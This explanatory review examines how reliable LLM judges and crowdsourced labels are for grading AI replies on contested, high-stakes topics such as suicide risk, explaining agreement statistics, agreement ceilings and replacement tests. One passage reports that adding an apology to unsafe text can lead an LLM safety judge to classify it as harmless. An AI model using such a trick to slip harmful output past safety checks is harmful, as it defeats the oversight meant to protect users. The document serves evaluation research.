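# How reliable are LLM judges and crowdsourced labels on contested, high-stakes questions?

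## Who grades AI answers, and what makes a question contested

An LLM judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted or trained to grade the answers of AI systems. A crowd label is a grade from a paid non-specialist recruited through an online platform. Developers use both in place of expert labels, which come from people with recognised training or experience in the subject, because experts are slow and expensive. This often works for simple material. It is much less clear that it works for answers about suicide risk, law, ethics or politics, where a bad grade can do harm and experts may disagree about the right grade.

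Whether an AI answer needs a grader depends on its form. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test, but, as Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *Judging the Judges* (2024), such tests limit which abilities can be examined and look less and less like the way people use these models. A program can also compare free text with a stored answer, but if it requires an exact match, it rejects a correct answer wrapped in a sentence, and chat models tend to answer in sentences. In the trivia tests that Thakur and colleagues ran, exact matching fell 26 percentage points short of the agreement that human graders reached. Often there is no stored answer to compare with, because some prompts, such as a message from a person in distress, have no single correct reply that someone could write down in advance.

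### What a grader sees and returns

An expert, a crowdworker and an LLM judge do roughly the same job. Each reads a question and an answer, usually with a rubric (written criteria for scoring), and returns a verdict. Sometimes the task is even worded the same way. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users played by LLMs, with many of the users at some risk of suicide. Three licensed clinicians, from a pool of six, rated each conversation on a 30-item form, and the LLM judges received the same conversations, items and instructions. The items fed into ratings, from "Best Practice" down to "High Potential for Harm", on five dimensions of safety.

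Other verdicts are simpler, such as those in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human-rights questions. Its LLM judges return a label, "Aligned" or "Misaligned", and a score from 1 (fully aligned) to 9 (fully misaligned). In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off between comparing answers and scoring them individually. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, so comparing 50 of them with one another takes 1,225 match-ups per question. Individual scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is also limited for safety, because it ranks two answers without showing whether either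 is acceptable.

Zheng and colleagues also tested giving the judge a reference answer. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without one and in 3 of 20 with one. But contested questions have no agreed answer to give the judge.

A rubric with points splits the verdict into many smaller ones. For HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), and the grader marks whether the answer meets it. LLM judges can also explain their verdicts in writing, but Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues caution in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that the studies they reviewed on this point never checked whether such explanations reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

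### Where the grades go

Some grades only count toward a benchmark score, while others are used to train the model. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), GPT-4.1 marks each HealthBench criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. If the judge overrates a habit, training will reinforce it. People also supply training grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes crowdworkers who choose between answers, carry out safety evaluations and try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers also use human labels to train safety filters such as Llama Guard, which checks users' messages and a chatbot's answers.

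Companies also consult grades before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental-health situations. It also reports automated evaluations on over 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, which scored a new GPT-5 model 91% compliant with OpenAI's own description of desired behaviour, against 77% for its predecessor. The value of these scores depends on the quality of that description. OpenAI runs evaluations that it built with clinicians on new models before release. Anthropic also tests its models on suicide and self-harm before release, and it considers outside evaluators' findings on systemic risks when making launch decisions.

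### One reply, two verdicts

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that life feels pointless, and the chatbot answers warmly and asks what has been happening. One clinician marks the reply safe because it keeps the person talking, while another marks it unsafe because it doesn't include a crisis line.

Both verdicts have support. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated 360 chatbot replies, often very differently. One worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". On the other side, the rubric that Bentley and colleagues used puts a failure to provide crisis resources "when indicated" under High Potential for Harm. That rubric also rates supportive conversation separately, and this reply might well earn the top rating there. Another of the three psychiatrists gave high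 marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, so a clinician who shared that view could also fault this reply for leaving out the reminder.

The two clinicians may disagree about a fact. One thinks the person is worn out and low, the other thinks the person is suicidal, and the text doesn't show who is right. Anthropic describes users' intentions in such conversations as "often genuinely ambiguous". A grader has only a transcript, without the posture and history that a clinician could consider in a consulting room. Even clinicians' judgement predicts suicide risk only marginally better than chance, according to a meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues. Still, more information would help, and one more message from the person might settle the disagreement.

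Graders may also disagree because the criteria are vague. Two clinicians who read the person's state the same way could still differ over whether "life feels pointless" is enough to make a crisis line "indicated". Some evidence suggests that narrower wording helps. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) used ten medical scenarios in which two actors each played the patient, and primary care physicians and two AI systems took the doctor's role. Case-specific criteria produced much the same ranking of the three both times, but several broad criteria, such as explaining information clearly, did not. *Autorubric* (2026) offers weaker support. Across 2,793 judgments of criteria, disagreement was 27.9% where the criterion asked for critical analysis and 14–15% where it asked for enumeration or depth. However, disagreement was highest, at 36.7%, on numerical thresholds,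 which are precise, though that figure comes from only 30 judgments.

Clinicians who agree about the person's state and about what every word of the rubric means can still disagree about how a chatbot should respond. One may hold that it must never leave a person at risk without a route to human help, while another holds that offering a hotline number too early may end the only conversation the person was willing to have. Researchers could study how often people leave, but how to weigh a person who leaves against a person who never got the number is a question of values, which no study of user behaviour can answer. Jafari and colleagues think their psychiatrists differed in this way, each holding a coherent clinical philosophy. Values also affect crowd labels. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that raters' moral values influence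 their judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background does.

In the strict sense, a question is contested when informed people disagree about it and no accepted method settles who is right. Conflicts of value clearly qualify. A factual dispute qualifies only if nobody can get the missing evidence, which is fairly common when graders read an isolated transcript. Vague criteria make a question look contested until someone rewrites them. In practice these causes mix, and you can't tell how much each contributed from two conflicting verdicts alone. Some disagreement also comes from inconsistent raters rather than any real dispute. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

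### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently raters give the same item the same rating. Validity is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues say that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

A judge that marks a reply safe if it contains a crisis number, and unsafe otherwise, would be perfectly reliable. If it graded the warm reply above a hundred times, it would return "unsafe" every time. But it would also pass a reply that gave the number and told the person to stop complaining. Real judges have similar faults. Chehbouni and colleagues describe experiments in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead an LLM safety judge to classify it as harmless.

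Agreement between graders is mostly evidence that they are consistent, not that they are correct. Two clinicians from the same school may agree because they share a blind spot, and an LLM judge may agree with crowdworkers because both reward a confident tone. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two clinicians may each be consistently applying a different, defensible standard.

### From cheap labels to LLM judges

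The case for cheap grades goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to label text that experts had already labelled. They bought 21,690 labels across five tasks for $25.82. When rating the emotions in news headlines, about four non-experts, averaged together, agreed with other experts as well as a single expert did, although for fear even ten non-experts fell short. In a task about the meaning of the word "president", the workers voted 9 to 1 against one expert label, and the expert label was wrong. All five tasks took only multiple-choice or numerical answers.

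Fifteen years later Zheng and colleagues made a similar case for LLM judges. They collected answers from six models to the 80 two-turn questions in their MT-Bench. They then compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Random voting would give 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random voting. LLM judges became popular because of the finding that a model matched human preferences as well as humans did.

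That result does not carry over to contested questions, for reasons that have little to do with GPT-4's age. The questions covered general chat, from travel writing to maths and coding, and Zheng and colleagues write that the study "largely neglects safety". They expected a modified prompt to extend the method to harmlessness. A new prompt can change the judge's criteria, but it cannot supply human verdicts that informed people accept as correct. The raters are also a problem. Graduate students can tell a clear explanation of interest rates from a muddled one, but there is no particular reason to think their preferences match clinical judgement about a reply to someone in crisis.

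Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better. Contested cases are mostly close ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested the effect of human disagreement directly, using 13 LLMs and three human raters per text. In the studies where human raters were more consistent overall, the models' average agreement with one human was about 0.89 when the other two humans agreed and 0.66 when they split. The task was labelling texts from a codebook, so the drop may be larger or smaller for chatbot replies, but agreement probably still falls. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people.

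Disagreement between a judge and human graders is also harder to interpret when the humans disagree with each other. Thakur and colleagues chose trivia because human graders almost never disagree about it, so they could treat a gap between judge and humans as the judge's error. Their best judge, Llama-3 70B, was 8 points behind the humans on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. But the two clinicians disagreed about the reply without a crisis line. A judge that marks it safe agrees with one and contradicts the other, so counting matches can't show whether the judge made a mistake.

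## How agreement is calculated, and what the numbers hide

Most studies of LLM judges start with percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It works for any set of labels and is easy to understand, but raters can match often without judging anything. If two people each mark 93 of 100 replies safe, choosing which 93 at random, they will match on about 87.

### Taking out chance

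Cohen's kappa is the usual correction when two raters assign unordered labels such as "safe" and "harmful":

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

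Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies. Both say safe 88 times, both say harmful twice, and they split on the other ten, five in each direction. Agreement is 90%. Each rater says safe 93 times and harmful 7 times, so chance agreement is pₑ = 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If both instead say safe 45 times and harmful 45 times, with the same ten splits, agreement is still 90%, but pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

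Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement you would expect if you pooled all the raters' labels and drew pairs at random. For the two batches, alpha is 0.24 and 0.80, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it can handle three or more raters, raters who skipped some items, and ordered scores, where it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. With squared distances on a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

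Statisticians also disagree about how to estimate chance agreement. Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an early version of their trivia study, then replaced it with Scott's pi because of theoretical problems with kappa. The formulas in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* show that Cohen's chance term uses each rater's own label frequencies, while Scott's uses their average. The two statistics differ when one rater is more lenient. If a judge marks 90% of replies safe, a clinician marks 60% safe, and they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.29 and pi is 0.20. Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is lower.

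Correcting for chance agreement can make a judge look much less reliable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026, partly on the human votes from MT-Bench. On those votes, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51, the highest of any judge. The gap between the two figures was 34 to 41 points for every judge.

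Chance probably explains only part of that gap. The match rate excludes comparisons that the humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Without ties, and with the two remaining verdicts about equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, so much of the remaining drop probably comes from how the judges handled ties. In the worked example, chance agreement was 50% in the balanced batch and 87% in the lopsided one, which contradicts Norman and colleagues' claim that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

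### Scores and rankings

Many rubrics produce scores instead of labels, and exact matching is too strict for scores. Suppose a clinician scores three replies 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a judge scores them 1, 3 and 5. Percent agreement is zero, but both put the replies in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) replaces the scores with ranks and measures how closely the two orders match. Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is also 1 here because the judge is always two points lower.

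The intraclass correlation (ICC) can either count that two-point gap or ignore it. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* sets out the standard model, in which the score that rater j gives item i has four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

These are the overall mean, the item's own level, the rater's habitual harshness or leniency, and leftover error. The ICC is the share of variation that comes from the items, and it has two common versions:

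ICC for consistency = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₑ)

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

The second counts differences in harshness as disagreement. For the clinician and the judge above, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67.

The right version depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of attractiveness ratings. If researchers only want the highest- and lowest-rated faces, a rater who always scores lower does little harm, but if they select faces above a fixed score, the raters need absolute agreement. Similarly, a developer can still use a consistently harsh judge to find out which of two chatbot models is safer. But if the developer releases only replies that score 4 or more, the clinician above would pass two of the three replies and the judge would pass one.

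Thakur and colleagues showed in 2024 that agreement with human graders can be a poor guide to how well a judge ranks or scores models. Two of their weaker graders, Mistral 7B and a simple program that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the reply, had a Scott's pi of only 0.66 and 0.64 against human graders. Yet they ranked the nine models under test almost exactly as the humans did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Nine is a small number of models to rank, but the result is plausible for graders whose errors are consistent across models. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score.

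An ICC is hard to interpret unless its type is reported. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, three raters compared the factuality of a small medical model with GPT-4o's on 50 items. For a single rater, the ICC was −0.095, 0.076 or 0.143, depending on the type. For the average of the three raters, it ranged from −0.353 to 0.334. None of these values is good, but a reader who saw only 0.334 would think the ratings were more reliable than a reader who saw only −0.353.

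### When the harmful label is rare

Safety data often look like the lopsided batch, with one label far more common than the other. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two of the three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, with a kappa of 0.45. In a second experiment they agreed less often (83.7%), but their kappa was higher, at 0.49. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 83% in the first case and 68% in the second.

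The contrast is sharper in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers translated chatbot replies into five languages and checked whether each judge gave every version the same verdict. For replies about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judge Command-A repeated its safety verdict 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. For replies to prompts about violence, crime and similar harms, Llama-3.3-70B repeated its verdict 97.4% of the time, with an alpha of 0.79. The researchers report both figures throughout because each can mislead. They read high raw agreement with a low alpha as a sign that one label dominates, but warn that alpha can drop or become unstable even when judges nearly always agree.

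A kappa of 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean that the two raters are bad at their job. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that even when two raters' accuracy stays fixed, high agreement tends to occur with low kappa once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. The worked example fits this pattern. Suppose two raters each label 95% of safe replies and 95% of harmful replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If half the replies are harmful, then of every 100 replies the raters would, on average, both label about 45 "safe", both label about 45 "harmful" and disagree on about 10. If only 2% are harmful, those counts would be about 88, 2 and 10. These are the two batches from before, so equally skilled raters can produce a kappa of 0.80 or 0.23.

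But the low kappa does reflect a real problem with the labels. In the lopsided batch, each rater flags about seven replies, of which only about two are harmful. When one rater flags a reply, the other confirms it two times in seven. Anyone who needs to find the dangerous replies therefore can't rely on a single flag, which the 90% figure doesn't show. Kappa is a poor way to compare raters' skill across datasets, but a low kappa is a good reason to be cautious about the harmful labels in a given dataset.

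The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed the coefficient AC1, partly to avoid such drops. It keeps kappa's formula but changes the chance term, which for two labels is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items the raters mark safe. This term shrinks as one label becomes more dominant, while kappa's grows. In the lopsided batch it is 0.13 instead of 0.87, which gives an AC1 of about 0.89.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. The table adds a third batch in which the raters never once agree that a reply is harmful.

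| | Harmful label rare | Labels balanced | No agreement on harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 88 | 45 | 90 |
| Both say harmful | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| Split, five each way | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

AC1 is nearly the same in the first and third batches, and before rounding it is slightly higher in the third. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports the same pattern. When raters agree only on the common label, AC1 stays very close to raw agreement, while kappa can turn negative. AC1 is reasonable when both labels matter about equally, but it should not be the only figure for suicide risk, where the rare label is the reason for grading.

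Chance-corrected agreement can also be misleading. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested how LLM judges grade AI agents' use of software tools. Average agreement between judges was 79.1% when they had a reference answer and 92.6% when they did not, and kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.56. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the rise to a prompt that restricted verdicts to a narrower range, not to real consensus.

Averages over many criteria can also hide low agreement on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) compared human consensus ratings of replies to users showing signs of psychosis with the majority vote of three judges, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi. Overall kappa was 0.74, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends a similar check within a single scale, computing agreement for each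 category. For a safety judge, raw counts are probably the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any coefficient they like from them.

### The highest score a perfect judge could reach

Human labels contain noise, so even a flawless judge will not match them perfectly. The agreement ceiling estimates how closely such a judge could match them. The calculation starts from R₁, the reliability of one rater's score, which is roughly the expected correlation between two randomly chosen raters.

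Think of each score as a true value plus random error, with variances T and E. Then R₁ = T / (T + E). Averaging k raters leaves the true value alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/k). Rewritten in terms of R₁, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

A perfect judge would return the true value every time. Its covariance with the average of k human raters is T, the variance of the true values, because the raters' random errors are uncorrelated with the true value. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of T / √(T × (T + E/k)), where E is the variance of one rater's errors. This simplifies to √Rₖ, where Rₖ is the reliability of the average, and it is the ceiling on a judge's expected correlation with that average. With R₁ = 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71 for one rater, 0.87 for three (R₃ = 1.5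 / 2 = 0.75) and 0.95 for ten.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a version for data where items have different numbers of ratings and some items divide raters more than others. It needs only the individual ratings, and Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with three ratings each. Cumlin tested it by splitting existing sets of ratings in half and using one half to predict how well the two would correlate. For one set of speech-quality ratings, the prediction was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. The worst of the four predictions was 0.258, against an actual correlation of 0.297. A standard ICC did much worse on film ratings, where the number of raters per film varied widely, giving 0.898 when the halves correlated at 0.728. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives essentially the same upper bound from the variance of the votes and the number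 of votes per item.

The ceiling helps to interpret a low correlation. Cumlin applied it to an automatic speech-quality model whose correlation with human ratings was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was lower too, at 0.70. Noisy ratings account for some of the drop in correlation, and the model accounts for the rest.

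It also explains why a judge can agree with people more than people agree with one another without being better than they are. In the example above, two separate panels of three raters would correlate at 0.75, while a perfect judge would correlate with either panel at 0.87. Similarly, GPT-4 agreed with voters 85% of the time on MT-Bench in 2023, while voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. If every voter had the same chance of departing from the majority on every question, a judge that always gave the majority answer would have matched about 89% of votes, more than GPT-4 did.

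All of this treats disagreement as random error around one true score. On a contested question that may be wrong. If half of a panel thinks a reply deserves a 2 and the other half a 6, the "true" score is 4, which nobody gave, and a judge that always says 4 has reached the ceiling. (Forcing each rater to pick one option, when several seem reasonable to them, adds a further distortion.)

A high ceiling also doesn't show that the labels are valid. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89, and the crowdworkers' had a reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. But the two panels' coherence scores correlated at only 0.04. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.57 with the experts and 0.03 with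 the crowdworkers. Each panel was measuring something consistently, but evidently not the same thing, and reliability figures cannot show which panel, if either, was measuring coherence. The experts had also seen one another's scores before their final round, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Persuading raters to agree raises the ceiling even if the scores they agree on are wrong.

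A judge's agreement with itself has the same limitation. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers and found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95. But both also favoured answers based on their position in the pair. Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time across both orders of each pair, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

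### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these coefficients answers the practical question of whether to use the model or hire another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test for that decision. It needs at least three human raters who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and it works like this:

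1. Set one human rater aside. For each item, calculate how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining humans, and how well the absent rater's label matches them.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The null hypothesis is that it isn't. A paired t-test on the item-by-item differences decides.
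4. Repeat for every rater, and correct for the number of tests, which keeps the expected share of false wins below 5%.
5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

The allowance, ε, is there because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since experts cost the most. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the judge on 85% of items, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 75%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the bar from 85% to 65%, so with enough items the judge wins the comparison despite being worse. When experts label high-stakes items, the judge therefore gets the largest allowance where mistakes matter most. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can instead set ε according to how serious errors would be, and can require the judge to beat more than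 half of the raters.

The choice of ε strongly affects how many models pass. Across the ten datasets, almost every model passed almost everywhere when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05.

At the recommended values, the six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly passed on restaurant reviews and on the framing of climate articles. On MT-Bench, which used three expert raters, none passed with a plain prompt. That sample had only about 82 comparisons per rater, so the result is weak evidence that the models were worse than the experts. It does show that a model can be widely used as a judge for a task without passing a test of whether it can replace a person.

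In the most relevant dataset, four experts assessed the emotional support that LLMs gave to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed, each beating three of the four experts, and the other four models failed. The overall pass hid large differences between the ten aspects the experts rated. All six models did well on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects, which often needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

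Rare labels are a problem for this test too. In one dataset of summaries, 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were a 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the humans on nearly every item. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the judge's label, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. Alpha may fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement, so if the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may drop to 0.56. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues reported results for 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset when told to reason before answering, and in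 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

A pass means least on contested questions, because the allowance grows as humans disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. A pass also shows only that the judge fits in with the people who happened to be in the pool. They also simulated pools of raters split into two camps with different views, and a judge that followed the larger camp usually passed, while one that followed the smaller camp rarely did when the larger one dominated the pool.

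### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe these numbers in words. On the most common scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. For alpha, many researchers follow Krippendorff's advice to rely on values of 0.80 or more and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. These cut-offs are also rules of thumb rather than mathematical thresholds.

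The labels on the Landis and Koch scale also depend on things that have little to do with the raters. Agreement between the two raters who were each right 95% of the time is "fair" on one batch and "substantial" on the other. Switching coefficients can also change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the scale to AC1.

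The ICC of an average rating can be high simply because there are many raters. *Housing Stakeholder Preferences for the "Soft" Features of Sustainable and Healthy Housing* quotes a common scale on which 0.75 or more is "excellent", and reports values above 0.9 for averages across groups of respondents. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 100 raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.1 would produce an average with a reliability of 0.92. That average would be stable, and "excellent" on this scale, even though any two raters barely agreed.

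Newer cut-offs have the same problem. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on judging whether answers matched known correct ones, and compared them with three trained annotators. To reach the top tier, a judge first needed a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, a conventional figure, and 36 did. Its kappa then had to be no more than one standard deviation below the humans' average, which left 27. A limit of half a standard deviation would have left 18, and a limit of 1.96 would have left 33. Comparing judges with humans is still better than using a fixed label, because it shows what people achieved on the same items, in this case a kappa of 0.80 on questions that had correct answers.

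A threshold makes more sense when it is based on the decision the grades will be used for. The developer of a judge that screens replies for suicide risk, for example, could decide in advance how many of the replies flagged by clinicians the judge may miss. "Substantial" agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge will stay within that limit. In the balanced batch, kappa was 0.80, but each rater marked as safe five of the fifty replies that the other called harmful.

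## What is lost when every rater must give one verdict

To check an LLM judge, researchers usually have several people each pick one option for an item, take the majority answer as the reference label, and count how often the judge gives the same answer. Norman and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers still rely on these exact matches. A majority vote discards the margin, so five clinicians who split three to two produce the same label as five who all agree. It also assumes that every item has one correct rating.

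*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an item can have more than one correct answer. It may be ambiguous, meaning that it leaves out information a rater would need to settle on one reading, or vague, meaning that the instructions don't show where to draw the line. The warm reply without a crisis line had both problems. A single careful rater could find both "harmful" and "not harmful" reasonable, but a form with two boxes would still make that rater tick one.

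### Picking one when both seem reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare two ways of asking. A forced choice allows exactly one option per item. A response set contains every option the rater considers reasonable. With two options there are three possible response sets ("harmful", "not harmful" or both), so a forced choice can't record them all. Their model connects the two formats:

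O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. E is the probability of each kind of slip, such as overlooking an option. F is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when only one is allowed. O is the observed share of labels that each option receives.

Suppose 40% of raters find only "harmful" reasonable, 30% find only "not harmful" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable. Nobody mislabels by accident, so E changes nothing. Raters who find both reasonable choose "harmful" 10% of the time, perhaps because they don't like to accuse. The share of "harmful" labels is then 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 43%. Now suppose a judge's repeated runs have the same 40/30/30 split, but it chooses "harmful" 90% of the time when both labels are reasonable. Its share is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 67%.

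| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only "harmful" is reasonable | 40% | 40% |
| Only "not harmful" is reasonable | 30% | 30% |
| Both are reasonable | 30% | 30% |
| Undecided who choose "harmful" | 10% | 90% |
| Labels that say "harmful" | 43% | 67% |
| Majority label | Not harmful | Harmful |
| Response sets that include "harmful" | 70% | 70% |

The standard check counts this item as an error by the judge, although the judge and the people assess the reply in the same way. Rater mistakes distort the labels further. If one in ten of the raters who find only "harmful" reasonable misread the reply and answered as if only "not harmful" were reasonable, the share of people choosing "harmful" would drop from 43% to 39%. Small panels also make the result depend more on chance. With 43% of raters choosing "harmful", a random panel of three would still return a "harmful" majority about 40% of the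 time.

Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how many choose "harmful", but it doesn't reveal their views, because different views can produce the same labels. If 43% choose "harmful", it could be that nobody was undecided and the raters split 43 to 57, or that everyone found both options reasonable and 43% happened to pick "harmful". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal their response sets (the options each rater finds reasonable) only if the form has an option for every possible set. An LLM judge can therefore look better than it is by producing the same labels as people whose response sets differ from its own.

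The model assumes that, for any given item, all raters make accidental errors at the same rate and lean the same way when undecided. This is a strong simplification, because real panels probably mix cautious raters with lenient ones.

### Choosing the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues then asked what happens to a developer who tests several judges and picks the one with the best forced-choice agreement. The first version of their study tested five commercial models on toxicity. It used Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The final version, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues' *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. (The first version gave 34%, for toxicity alone.)

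The researchers could ask the models for both kinds of rating. In the version with eight models, they sampled each model ten times per item, asking for the single best option in one prompt and for every option that could reasonably apply in another. The existing human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed the human response sets by assuming a value for β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one ("toxic", for example). In the worked example, β is 0.47 for the people, because 27 of every 57 "not harmful" labels come from undecided raters, and 0.09 (3 in 33) for the judge.

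The models leaned in different ways. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, for example, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The researchers tried values of β for human raters across the range they had found in the models, and the forced-choice measures became less reliable as the human β rose.

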